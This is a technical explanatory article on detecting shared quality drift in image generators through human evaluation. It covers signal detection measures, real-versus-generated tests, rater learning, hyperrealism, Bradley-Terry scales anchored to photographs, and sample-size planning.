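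The last row partly supports FID. Guidance is a setting that pushes each image to fit its label more closely. Stronger guidance produced the most convincing images of all eleven generators but the worst FID. It also reduced variety. By the researchers' measure, 100 images of one class were equivalent to about 6 distinct images with stronger guidance and 14 without, compared with 16 for real photographs. FID penalises that loss, while people who judge one image at a time may not notice it. Variety doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because GigaGAN was less varied than most of the diffusion models and still had a better FID than several of them.

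For the portrait team, the same result is a warning that this test can miss a global style, such as an overused blurred background.

The error rates in both studies are out of date as measures of image quality, though the methods are less dated. The generators were trained on single collections of images, the larger pictures in the 2023 study were only 256 pixels wide, and current generators are far better.

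People wrongly rejected 14.5% of real images shown alongside StyleGAN-XL's output, but 29.4% of those shown alongside LDM's, although both sets of real images came from the same pool of 2,000. Signal detection theory predicts this difference. Raters who know that half the images are real will place their cut-off near the midpoint between real and generated images, which lies closer to the real images when the fakes are better. The share of real images that raters reject is therefore not a measure of the images themselves, and it can be interpreted only together with the hit rate.

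### How the test exposes shared drift

Stein and colleagues call their design an absolute comparison because every generator is compared with the same real images, so its score doesn't depend on which other generators were in the study. This fixed baseline is the advantage that matters for drift. They also note that eleven generators need only eleven tests, while comparing every pair would take 55, but the actual saving is smaller because a ranking doesn't require every pair.

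In the original example, generators A and B both moved from −0.4 to −1.6 on the naturalness line. With balanced raters, the team would expect the following.

| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| d' for A, and for B | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Error rate, single samples | 42.1% | 21.2% |
| Photograph picked out of a pair | 61.1% | 87.1% |
| A judged more natural than B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Both generators have become much easier to tell from photographs, while the vote between them is unchanged.

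*HYPE* tracks one generator over time, though the generator was improving. As StyleGAN trained on the small faces, people's error rate in telling its images from real ones rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then to 50.3%. Detecting this change did not require including another generator in the test.

Raters who like to use both answers equally often do little harm here, because half the samples are real photographs. If they saw only A's portraits, they would call half of them generated in both years, however waxy the portraits had become, and the test would miss the decline.

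A yearly test depends on this year's raters being as good at the task as last year's, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls the detection of generated images a moving target. The team can guard against differences between raters by showing the same raters photographs, last year's stored portraits and this year's portraits together. If the raters' cut-off is at −0.8, they will call 21.2% of the photographs, 34.5% of last year's portraits and 78.8% of this year's generated. The formula gives a d' of 0.4 for the old portraits and 1.6 for the new ones. If the raters are more suspicious and put the cut-off at 0, the shares rise to 50.0%, 65.5% and 94.5%, but both values of d' stay the same.

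The result still reflects every visible difference between portraits and photographs, so improvements in the hands could offset worse skin here too. The team could repeat the test with the pictures cropped to a patch of cheek. It could also ask raters what made each portrait look generated, as Kamali and colleagues did, collecting 34,675 comments along with the answers.

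## When real-versus-generated tests mislead

The d' for A's portraits could fall from 1.6 to 0.8 in a year without any change in generator A. It also depends on which portraits the team shows, what those portraits depict, who judges them and what the judges have learned about generated pictures.

### Hand-picked images

Visitors to Pavão's website classified 54% of images correctly, while participants in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* classified 85% correctly. Both studies showed pictures of individual people and used generators available in 2025, but they chose the generated pictures differently. Pavão ran each prompt several times in Midjourney and kept the most realistic results. In the portrait study, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each made one portrait for each of 70 real photographs.

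Pavão argues that people who post generated pictures online also pick their best ones. That is a good reason to select images when studying how easily someone could fool the public, but the result doesn't describe what a generator usually produces. The two studies also used different generators, photographs and participants, so selection may explain only part of the 31-point gap.

Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of selection by taking 39 of their hand-picked generated images and making at least 11 new ones from each prompt, all of which they kept. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. Selection lowered the detection rate by 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. A team that picks samples by hand could therefore change the ranking of generators as well as their scores.

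Accuracy varied even more between single images in the same experiment, from 32% to 99% for generated images and from 28% to 92% for real ones. The 76% average for generated images excludes those that more than 90% of people correctly identified as generated, so the d' of 1.35 calculated from it is probably too low for the full collection.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, avoided hand-picking images. They had six generators imitate each of 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They kept the first image from each attempt and retried only after a technical failure. The 136 participants recognised between 48.5% and 93.0% of the generated images, depending on the generator. The portrait team can also keep the first image and publish the results for each one, so that readers can see whether a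 few easy portraits account for most of the average.

### Who looks, and for how long

The 1,664 participants in the portrait study used their own phones or computers. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age, compared with 0.23 points on computers. Suppose the team's raters all use phones, and their average age is 30 one year and 45 the next. If their accuracy fell with age at the same rate, it would drop by about 9 points. For balanced raters, a drop from 85% to 76% lowers d' from 2.07 to 1.41, and the team would wrongly conclude that the portraits had become more natural.

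Raters' ages also affected the gap between the two generators. Phone users recognised 80% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88% of Imagen 3's, but accuracy fell faster with age for ChatGPT-4o. By the study's estimates, the gap would be more than 5 points wider in a group 20 years older. The participants were volunteers who found the test online, so accuracy may not fall at the same rates in other groups. The team should still recruit the same mix of ages each year, have everyone use the same kind of screen, and assign raters to generators at random.

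Some of the study's other precautions are worth copying. The researchers counted only first attempts, gave no feedback after the practice trials and never showed a participant two versions of the same face. They also put the same white patch over one corner of every picture, so that participants could not use a mark there to tell which pictures were generated. Tan and colleagues removed one generator's watermark by cutting off the bottom 8% of its images, which may have left those images with a recognisable shape. Practice trials also help because people may start out suspicious. In an experiment by Kamali and colleagues, participants initially answered "fake" 63% of the time, but this bias shrank after a few images.

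Viewing time also affects accuracy. When Kamali and colleagues varied the display time at random, people recognised 72% of generated images after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. Slower answers were also more accurate in Pavão's study, but in Tan and colleagues' study, accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers and 61% for the slowest. People in the last two studies took as long as they liked and probably spent longer on harder pictures. Only random assignment separates the effect of time from the difficulty of the picture. The team should use the same time limit in each yearly test.

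### Raters who have learned the look

People may become better at recognising generated pictures as they see more of them. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), participants who reported more experience with such images tended to detect them better, and the portrait study found a similar correlation. Neither result shows that experience caused the difference. The portrait study notes that establishing whether people have improved would require measurements at several dates.

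In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) divided 97 images into two sets and gave 32 US intelligence analysts half an hour of training. One group judged set A before the training and set B afterwards, and the other group did the reverse. Each set therefore had both trained and untrained judges, so the experiment could separate the effect of training from any difference in difficulty between the sets.

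Training raised the analysts' accuracy at telling real photographs from generated images by 9 percentage points, from a baseline of 72%, although the images and their generators had not changed. Accuracy rose by 14 points on real photographs and by 4 on generated images, and the smaller gain could be chance. The trainer showed the analysts photographs with ordinary focus and compression faults to teach them that a fault doesn't prove an image is generated. Earlier training on faces, including the training in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, helped people catch fakes but also made them reject more real faces.

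The gain was largest for close-up portraits, at 40 points, and there was no clear change for other kinds of picture. The researchers suggest that analysts had been looking for bad hands, which are mostly out of frame in a close-up, and then learned to notice waxy skin. This estimate comes from a small part of the data, but it concerns the kind of picture and fault that the portrait team is studying. Raters might learn something similar from a year of seeing waxy portraits online.

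The team can measure such learning with a frozen set of last year's stored portraits and photographs. Suppose the d' results are as follows.

| | Last year's raters | This year's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's portraits (frozen) | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| This year's portraits | | 1.50 |

Without the frozen set, the team would see d' rise from 0.80 to 1.50 and blame the generator for the whole 0.70 increase. The first row shows that 0.36 of the increase comes from the raters, so the generator accounts for the remaining 0.34.

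This split assumes that learning adds the same amount to every d'. If this year's raters instead perceive all differences with less noise, every d' grows by the same factor, here 1.16 / 0.80 = 1.45. The new portraits would then have a d' of 1.50 / 1.45 = 1.03 in last year's units. The generator's share would be only 1.03 − 0.80 = 0.23. Under both assumptions, the new portraits are easier to recognise than the old ones.

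Raters may also learn to spot one particular flaw, such as this year's waxy skin. In that case, d' could rise for the new portraits and hardly at all for the frozen ones, and the team would wrongly attribute the increase to the generator. To check for this, the team can include photographs with artificially smoothed skin in the frozen set. If this year's raters recognise those more easily than last year's did, they have become better at noticing smooth skin. The team should also keep the frozen set private, because raters who have already seen the pictures may remember the answers.

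### Generated faces that seem more real than real ones

In some experiments, people judge generated faces to be real more often than they do real faces, an effect called hyperrealism. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 white Americans 100 white faces each, half photographs and half made by StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones.

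Participants' accuracy was about 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and d' averaged −0.49. If the generated faces had matched real ones in every visible respect, accuracy would have been about 50%. To score reliably below that, participants must have seen a difference and interpreted it the wrong way. Reversing all their answers would have made them right 57% of the time. The result therefore doesn't mean the generated faces were more natural than photographs in the ordinary sense.

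Miller and colleagues then had 610 other people rate the faces on 14 attributes, without telling them that some were generated. The generated faces looked more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable, than the real ones. People in the first experiment had tended to judge familiar, well-proportioned faces to be real. A computer program classified 94% of the faces correctly from the 14 ratings alone.

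A negative d' could therefore hide drift. Suppose the d' for A's portraits goes from 0.4 to −0.5 because its faces have become more average. A team that treats a lower d' as better would report an improvement, although the portraits now differ from photographs in a new way. The team should treat any d' clearly above or below 0 as a perceptible difference. It could also show labelled examples to a second group of raters before the test. If their d' is positive, people can learn to interpret the difference correctly.

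Hyperrealism doesn't occur with every generator or every kind of face. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found it for white faces but not for others, perhaps because most of StyleGAN2's training faces were white. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces of several ethnicities from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Its 172 participants judged 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real. The generated faces also looked slightly more distinctive than the real ones, not more average. With cloned voices, people judged 56% of real recordings and 49% of clones to be real. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found no hyperrealism with the same set of voices.

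Averages can still hide the effect in single images. In *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content*, people rated generated food pictures as less realistic on average, but rated 14 of the 60 as more realistic than their real counterparts. If some of A's portraits seem more real than photographs and others seem less real, the two groups may cancel out and leave d' near 0.

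Hyperrealism probably doesn't help faces with waxy skin pass as human. Miller and colleagues found that smoother skin made people less likely to judge a face human, after controlling for the other attributes. Ivory and colleagues found that participants who said they relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate.

### Obvious faults and bland pictures

Because one malformed hand gives a portrait away, better hands can hide worse skin, as in this invented case with 100 portraits a year.

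| | Last year | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits with a malformed hand, all recognised | 40 | 10 |
| Other portraits | 60 | 90 |
| Other portraits recognised | 15 (25%) | 45 (50%) |
| Total recognised | 55 | 55 |

The total is the same, although the share of portraits with normal hands that raters recognise as generated has doubled. If raters mistake 20% of photographs for generated pictures in both years, d' stays at 0.97 for all the portraits but rises from 0.17 to 0.84 for those with normal hands. The team can detect this change by having a separate group mark faults beforehand, then reporting results separately for the portraits without marked faults.

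Raters' explanations are less reliable for finding the change. In the web experiment by Kamali and colleagues, 61% of comments mentioned anatomy and 30% mentioned style, but people may find it easier to describe a bad hand than an odd texture. Participants in *Human vs. AI* often gave their "general impression" as the main reason for an answer, which could easily come from style.

The opposite problem is a style so plain that raters have little to notice. In the web experiment, 16% of generated portraits were among the hardest tenth of images to recognise, compared with 3% of posed groups. The researchers suggest that blurred backgrounds and simple poses leave fewer places for errors to show. If a generator drifted towards close-ups with blurred backgrounds, its images might therefore become harder to recognise as generated while their range narrowed.

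Showing several pictures at once would help reveal such a change. In the earlier example of blurred backgrounds, a rater who answers "generated" whenever the background is blurred would catch 95% of A's street portraits but also reject 40% of the photographs. Suppose instead that the rater sees nine pictures from one source and answers "generated" if at least seven have a blurred background. If the pictures are independent, this rule catches 99% of A's sets and wrongly rejects only 2.5% of the sets of photographs. Real raters may not count blurred backgrounds, but they are more likely to notice the pattern when they see it repeated.

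### Pictures with no real counterpart

Anyone who sees a realistic picture of a dragon knows that it isn't an ordinary photograph. If the team included prompts for such pictures, d' would rise even if the generator rendered them perfectly. Less fanciful scenes can have the same problem. Kamali and colleagues describe "sociocultural implausibilities", such as a selfie with a bear or people in bathing suits at a funeral, where viewers can tell from the content that the picture is generated.

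Generated paintings can be compared with paintings by people, but comparing them with photographs would be pointless. The team could mix generated and human-made watercolours and ask raters which are which. This would measure how closely the generator imitates human watercolours, and it would need a separate d' from the one for photographs.

Tan and colleagues avoided these problems by writing their prompts from real photographs and steering the generators away from cartoons, posters and other stylised pictures. But such prompts can produce pictures that closely resemble the original photographs. Pavão points out that a participant who sees two very similar pictures may guess that one is real and the other generated. Each participant should therefore see only one picture from each pair.

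Even among realistic subjects, people can be more suspicious of some than others. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people recognised 71% of the generated receipts but only 57% of the generated pictures of damaged electronics. They also mistook 51% of the real receipts for generated ones, compared with 31% of the real electronics pictures. They were worse at telling real from generated for receipts (d' = 0.52) than for electronics (d' = 0.66), so the higher detection rate for receipts reflects greater suspicion. The team should calculate d' separately for each type of scene.

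High detectability is sometimes not a defect. A visible watermark deliberately makes every portrait easy to recognise. A user who asks for a glossy magazine cover wants a picture that nobody would mistake for a phone snapshot. Ivory and colleagues found that listeners who paid more attention to breathing were better at recognising cloned voices, but the lack of natural breaths may not matter in a station announcement. Before treating a high d' as a loss, the team should check that its users would want the difference removed.

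### What a result at chance level means

A d' close to 0 would mean only that these raters, on average, could hardly tell these portraits from these photographs under the test's conditions. The wider the test's margin of error, the larger the difference it could have missed.

A detection rate near 50% does not show that people can't tell generated images from real ones. Tan and colleagues describe performance on Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance because participants recognised 48.5% of its pictures as generated. But the same participants called only 35.8% of real photographs generated. The two rates give a d' of 0.33, which is small but unlikely to be chance given the number of answers. Overall accuracy can also be close to 50% but still reliably above it. Pavão's title, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, is slightly too strong for an accuracy of 53.8% with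 a standard error of 1 percentage point.

Chance performance also doesn't show that the pictures are varied, attractive or faithful to their prompts, and it doesn't rule out a change of style, such as more blurred backgrounds.

Finally, the team can learn little about the best raters from the average score. Ivory and colleagues' participants classified 54% of voices correctly on average, and about a third of them scored at or below chance, but some did much better. The team can check for strong raters by comparing the spread of individual scores with what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten pictures right. If 5 of 100 raters score that high, the team should test those five again with new pictures, since one of them probably got lucky.

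## Placing comparison results on a fixed scale

A vote between A's portraits and B's can reveal a small difference between the generators, but not how natural either set looks. To measure that while still using comparisons, the team can include photographs and last year's portraits in the vote. It can also collect some ratings and fit one model to both the votes and the ratings.

### Photographs and an older generator as contestants

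The first method uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

1. Choose the fixed items, here phone snapshots and stored portraits from last year's A.
2. Show raters pairs drawn from all the sources, on random sides, and ask about one attribute.
3. Count how often each source beats each of the others.
4. Set the photographs to 0 and give every other source a starting position.
5. Calculate how many wins the formula predicts for each source. If a source won more often than predicted, move it up, and if it won less often, move it down.
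6. Repeat step 5 until predicted and actual wins match. These are the positions that make the votes most probable.
7. Report each generator's distance from the photographs.

In an invented example, last year's study put the photographs at 0, A at −1.0 and B at −1.4. This year, raters cast 200 votes on each of six pairs.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, last year's A | 148 | 52 |
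| Photographs, A | 170 | 30 |
| Photographs, B | 181 | 19 |
| Last year's A, A | 136 | 64 |
| Last year's A, B | 157 | 43 |
| A, B | 118 | 82 |

The starting position is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses against photographs. For A, this is ln(30/170) = −1.73. From the starting positions, the formula predicts 222 wins for A over its three pairs, but A won only 30 + 64 + 118 = 212, so its position has to move down.

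| | Start | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Final position | Position last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's A (stored) | −1.05 | 339 | 345 | −1.01 | −1.00 |
| A | −1.73 | 222 | 212 | −1.80 | −1.00 |
| B | −2.25 | 140 | 144 | −2.23 | −1.40 |

A has fallen by 0.80 and B by 0.83, although A still gets 59% of the votes when compared with B, almost the same as last year. The stored portraits' positions have hardly changed, so this year's raters probably see about the same differences as last year's did. If the votes are independent, the margin of error on this year's positions is a little under 0.3.

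Win rates would be harder to interpret because, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out, they depend on the quality of the opponents. A won 35% of all its comparisons but 59% of those against B. A win rate against photographs alone avoids this problem, and the formula can turn it into a distance.

Some researchers already include real photographs in studies of this kind. In *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 24 people made 4,800 choices about which of two images had the more realistic texture. The images came from eight generators and two sets of real photographs, and both sets ranked clearly above every generator. The researchers needed only a ranking, because they used the votes to check whether automated metrics put the sources in the right order, but a study of drift also has to publish the distances between the sources.

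### Fixing the unit as well as the zero

Setting the photographs to 0 fixes one point on the scale but not the size of its unit, which depends on raters' precision, meaning how consistently they choose. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) shows that votes alone cannot separate the unit's size from raters' precision, because doubling every position and halving the precision leaves every predicted vote the same.

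Suppose this year's raters perceive naturalness less precisely, so every gap shrinks by a quarter. The fit would then put the stored portraits at −0.75 and A at −1.35. If the team subtracted last year's −1.0 from A's new position, it would underestimate A's loss as 0.35. The stored portraits have not changed, so their true position is still −1.0. Dividing every position by 0.75 returns the stored portraits to −1.0 and A to −1.8.

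The software can do the same in one step by fixing the photographs at 0 and the stored portraits at −1.0, and estimating a slope, s:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (q_i − q_j)))

Here, s would be 0.75. Fixing both positions without letting the slope vary would force the votes onto last year's unit and distort the other positions. The correction also carries over any error in last year's −1.0, so having more than one stored generator helps.

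Evaluations of language models have the same difficulty. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fixes one reference at zero in each contest, but warns that ratings from different contests cannot simply be subtracted. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates game-playing AI agents and, when new ones join, uses the average rating of several unchanged models as its fixed level.

*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) gives the most complete procedure, which scores translation between Japanese and English. It uses frozen output from 20 systems, chosen so that their win rates ran from about 2% to 96% in steps of roughly 5 points. An AI judge compares a new system's translations of 70 texts with those of all 20, which takes 1,400 comparisons. The software adds the results to the stored votes among the 20 and fits the model separately for each new system, so no other new system can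 affect its score. A major change to the frozen set gets a new version number, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

This procedure would slightly understate drift because the software subtracts the average position of all 21 systems, including the newcomer, before converting the fitted positions to scores out of 10. If a newcomer were 1.0 worse, it would lower that average by about 0.05, and its score would reflect a loss of only 0.95. Averaging over only the 20 frozen systems would avoid this.

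### One model for ratings and comparisons

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, combine the two formats by assuming that both depend on the same latent quality. For comparisons, they use Thurstone's model, with a unit chosen so that a sample one unit better wins 75% of the votes. They call this unit a just-objectionable difference. For ratings, they assume a straight-line relationship:

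a × (rating of sample i) + b = q_i + error

The numbers a and b convert ratings to the comparison scale. A third number, c, describes how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons, and values above 1 mean that ratings are noisier. The analyst fixes a reference at 0, multiplies the probability of all the votes by that of all the ratings, and searches for the values of q, a, b and c that maximize the product. A weak assumption that the qualities are not spread too widely keeps the search stable.

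The straight line fitted two existing datasets well, with correlations of 0.98 for compressed video and 0.90 for the image collection TID2013 (the sign depends only on the direction of the rating scale). Ratings were noisier than comparisons in both datasets, with c at 1.5 and 1.24, but comparisons were noisier in LIVE, another image collection, where c was 0.8. Neither format is therefore always more precise, and the researchers suggest estimating c in a pilot and choosing the format accordingly. In TID2013, a rating took 7.7 seconds on average and a comparison took 3.4.

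Adding ratings barely changed the scale in the first two datasets. The ratings were more useful for joining groups of samples that nobody had compared with one another. For example, if one set of raters compares only indoor portraits and another compares only outdoor ones, their votes produce two separate scales. Ratings of both indoor and outdoor portraits can connect them.

The important number for detecting drift is b, because it represents raters' standards. If the team keeps last year's a and b, a shared loss lowers all the estimated qualities. But if the software estimates b afresh each year and the study has no photographs or stored portraits, the entire loss can appear as a change in b instead of a drop in estimated quality. The joint model therefore has the same weakness as ratings alone.

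*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item that represents the level raters consider neutral. The data determine only the distances between items, including this one, so the position of zero depends on a statistical assumption about typical scores.

Suppose A was 1.0 above the neutral level last year and B was 0.6 above it, and both have since lost 0.8. With plenty of data and the same assumption for every item, the model's score for A would fall by only 0.27, from 0.47 to 0.20, while the neutral level would seem to rise from −0.53 to 0. The analyst can recover the full loss of 0.8 only by subtracting the neutral level from A's score in each year, and only if raters' standards have stayed the same.

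Software that chooses the next question automatically can make shared drift harder to detect. Goldberger and Rudi want to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants. They note that ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the pool's average quality. Because the average doesn't affect which items are best, they designed their method not to reward learning it. A team looking for shared drift does need the average, so it should reserve a fixed share of its budget for ratings or comparisons with photographs.

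### Agreed ratings as anchors

The joint model uses every rating. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the order from comparisons and the level from a few ratings that people agree on.

The study used 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five different specialists judged each category, 15 in all, on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on each property, with example paintings available for each grade, which produced 3,750 ratings. After two days' rest, each specialist compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five properties, with ties allowed, for a total of 45,900 judgements.

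Kendall's W measures how well several people's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and property. But the comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, while the ratings took 7. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements, but it is less clear that comparisons used each hour better.

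The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so a simple average would mix quality with strictness. The researchers used this procedure instead:

1. For each category and property, pick up to two paintings at each of grades 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on which the experts disagreed least. These are the anchors.
2. Give each anchor a target Elo rating, with neighbouring grades 400 points apart, and start every painting at 1500.
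3. Go through the votes one at a time. Raise the winner and lower the loser by up to 32 points, depending on how surprising the result is, or by up to 6 if the pair includes an anchor.
4. After each pass through the votes, move every anchor 15% of the way back to its target. An anchor that has drifted 100 points too high comes down by 15.
5. After 150 passes, convert the ratings to a scale from 1 to 5 with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors.

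As a check, they also fitted a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties, devised by Roger Davidson. It finds the positions that maximise

Σ log P(each vote) − λ × Σ (q_i − target_i)²

The second sum covers only the anchors. Each anchor's target is its agreed rating minus 3, and λ, which sets how strongly the anchors' scores are pulled toward their targets, is 0.1. Raising every painting's score by the same amount leaves the first sum unchanged, so even a weak pull is enough to fix the overall level of the scores.

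The researchers then removed the anchors from both methods. They measured how far apart the two methods' scores were on the 1–5 scale and tested whether the scores had similar distributions in each of the 15 combinations.

| | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two methods | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Average difference in score | 0.157 | 0.282 |
| Combinations with no significant difference in distribution | 15 | 8 |

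Without anchors, the two methods still ranked the paintings in almost the same order, but their scores differed more, so the anchors helped set the level of the scores.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers also tuned the procedure to make the two methods agree. When they used anchors with an earlier setting of 1,200 points between grades, the average difference was 0.241 and 12 combinations passed the test, so part of the improvement comes from tuning. Agreement between the methods also isn't evidence that the scores are at the right level, since both methods use the same anchors. If the experts had rated all the anchors a point too low, both sets of scores would be too low.

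The experts judged the beauty and skill of paintings, so we can only infer that the method would work for naturalness. Comparisons had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception, and the smallest for colour. A concrete question about skin might therefore gain less from comparisons than the averages suggest. The study also took place at a single time, so it didn't test whether anchors can reveal drift.

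To detect drift with this method, the team would need anchors that carry over from year to year. It could select stored portraits whose ratings last year's raters agreed on and keep those ratings as this year's targets. If this year's raters set new targets, a change in their standards would shift the anchors too.

Zhao and colleagues also trained an AI scorer without human ratings. This scorer would miss shared drift, because it always puts the lowest and highest Elo ratings in the training set near the ends of the 1–5 scale.

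Ratings and comparisons can be combined with less effort by using comparisons only where ratings are too coarse. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), people first grade each picture against the original on a four-step scale. They then compare only pictures with the same grade, and the original serves as an extra item that fixes the level.

### When photographs win nearly every vote

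Votes can measure the distance between photographs and a generator only if the photographs sometimes lose, and they rarely lose to a generator that is far below them. If the gap were 6 units on the Bradley-Terry scale, photographs would win 99.75% of the time, and a study with 200 votes would have about a 60% chance of recording no losses. The software can add a prior to keep the estimated distance finite, but the estimate would then depend mostly on that prior. Jayasinghe and colleagues recommend such priors for sparse data, and the priors do make a ranking more stable, but they can't replace the missing information about distance.

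The solution is to add items between the two. The team could make two sets of smoothed photographs, about 2 and 4 units below the originals, then divide the same 200 votes among the three neighbouring pairs. The better item would win about 88% of the time, leaving roughly eight votes per pair for the worse one. Adding the three gaps would give the full distance with a margin of error of about 1.3, which is still imprecise but usable. For gaps below about 3 units, direct comparison is at least as efficient. Last year's portraits can serve as a link if they fall in between.

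Intermediate items also reduce the effect of careless votes. If 4% of votes are random, photographs can win at most 98% of votes on average, so a true gap of 6 would appear to be 3.8. If intermediate items split that gap into three steps of 2, the measured steps would add up to 5.6.

Comparisons have to connect every generator to the reference photographs, either directly or through other generators. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the original comparisons in TID2013 formed unconnected groups, so they collected 15,000 more to join them, including some with the undamaged images. They also warn that error accumulates with distance from the reference. A generator far from the photographs on the scale will have a less certain position than one close to them, even if both received the same number of votes.

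### When one line is not enough

All these methods place every sample on a single scale, although two portraits can be unnatural in different ways. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give the example of a blurred picture and a noisy one, which may both be one unit worse than the original but look clearly different. Similarly, A's waxy skin and B's malformed hands could put both generators at −1.8, and the score would not show which fault to fix.

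The positions can also mislead if raters notice different things in different pairs. Suppose the skin in A's portraits has become waxier since last year but the hands have improved. Raters comparing A's portraits with photographs notice the skin, and their votes put A at −2.6. Raters comparing them with last year's portraits notice the hands and slightly prefer the new portraits, which puts A at −0.7. The model would place A somewhere between the two, at a position that matches neither set of votes.

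The team can check for this by calculating A's position in two ways. In the worked example, using only the votes against photographs gives −1.73. Using last year's portraits as an intermediate step gives −1.05 + ln(64/136) = −1.80. The difference is well within the margin of error. If the results differed by much more than chance would explain, the team should report the separate votes instead of one position.

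How often a single line fails to fit the comparisons probably depends on the question. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which the Bradley-Terry model was a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs. The painting experts were more consistent. If an expert prefers painting 1 to painting 2, and 2 to 3, a single line implies that the expert also prefers 1 to 3. Between 0.1% and 4.5% of such triples broke this rule, depending on the expert. But each expert was judging one named property at a time, and two experts can each be consistent while using different lines.

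The team should therefore fit a separate scale for each attribute, with its own votes and intermediate items, such as smoothed photographs for skin.

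## How many raters and samples are needed

Each attribute rated on a separate scale needs its own set of judgements, which the team has to pay for. The number needed for each scale depends on the smallest change that matters, how much judgements vary and the risks of error the team accepts. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. They also aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the smallest change that matters if it is real.

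### The baseline

Suppose first that every judgement is independent of the others. The number of ratings needed per generator is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 390 ratings per generator. In the MUSHRA tests by Varadhan and colleagues, where the standard deviation was often around 20 points out of 100, that would be a difference of 4 points.

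For forced choices, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

where δ is the distance between the vote share and 50%. If raters perceive samples with the same noise in both formats, Thurstone's formula turns a gap of 0.2 into a vote share of 55.6%. So δ is 0.056, and the team needs about 620 votes. That is fewer answers than the 780 ratings for two generators, but each vote means looking at two portraits.

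Small gaps are common and need many more judgements to detect. In 14.2% of the image comparisons that Lee analysed from Pick-a-Pic, the vote share was within 10 points of an even split. It is safer to plan around the smallest change that matters, which the team has already written down, than to estimate the gap from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, as Lee suggests. In Lee's example, a 56% share in 50 pilot votes implies that about 730 votes are needed for 90% power. But a share based on 50 votes has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true gap could be much larger or zero.

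### A difference between generators and a shared loss

The same budget can be ample for one question and useless for another.

| Judgements | To find that B is 0.2 below A | To find that A and B have both lost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 390 per generator | 390 per generator for each year's portraits |
| Votes between A and B | 620 | No number is enough |
| Votes between this year's and last year's portraits | – | 620 per generator |
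| Votes between photographs and each generator | 1,540 per generator | 1,540 per generator in each year |

If generators A and B lose the same amount of quality, the vote between them doesn't change, so no number of these votes can detect the loss. If the two were equally good to begin with, a test with a 5% false positive rate will report a difference in 5% of studies, whether the team collects 600 votes or 6 million.

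The last row assumes that the photographs lie 1.0 above the better set of portraits and 1.2 above the worse one. This method needs more votes than comparing new portraits directly with stored ones, because the team has to estimate two vote shares and subtract one from the other.

The figure for ratings also has a condition: raters' standards must not move between the two sets. If all the ratings in one year share a small error, such as unusual strictness, extra ratings can't average it out. With a correlation of ρ between any two ratings from the same year, the variance of their mean is

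(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which approaches ρσ² as n grows. If ρ is only 0.01, each year's mean keeps an error of 0.1 standard deviations, and the difference between two years keeps an error of 0.14. A loss of 0.2 would be just 1.4 times that error even with unlimited ratings, short of the 1.96 that the test requires. Rating stored and new portraits in the same session avoids the problem.

Raters' standards may hold steady over short periods. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, sampled 113 listening tests from one year at Google and repeated them with the same recordings and questions. The mean opinion scores changed by 0.015 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. This is encouraging for a yearly study, but because the recordings were unchanged and each rating test contained only one system, the result doesn't show that scores would have fallen if the speech had become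 worse.

### Pairing on the same prompt and rater

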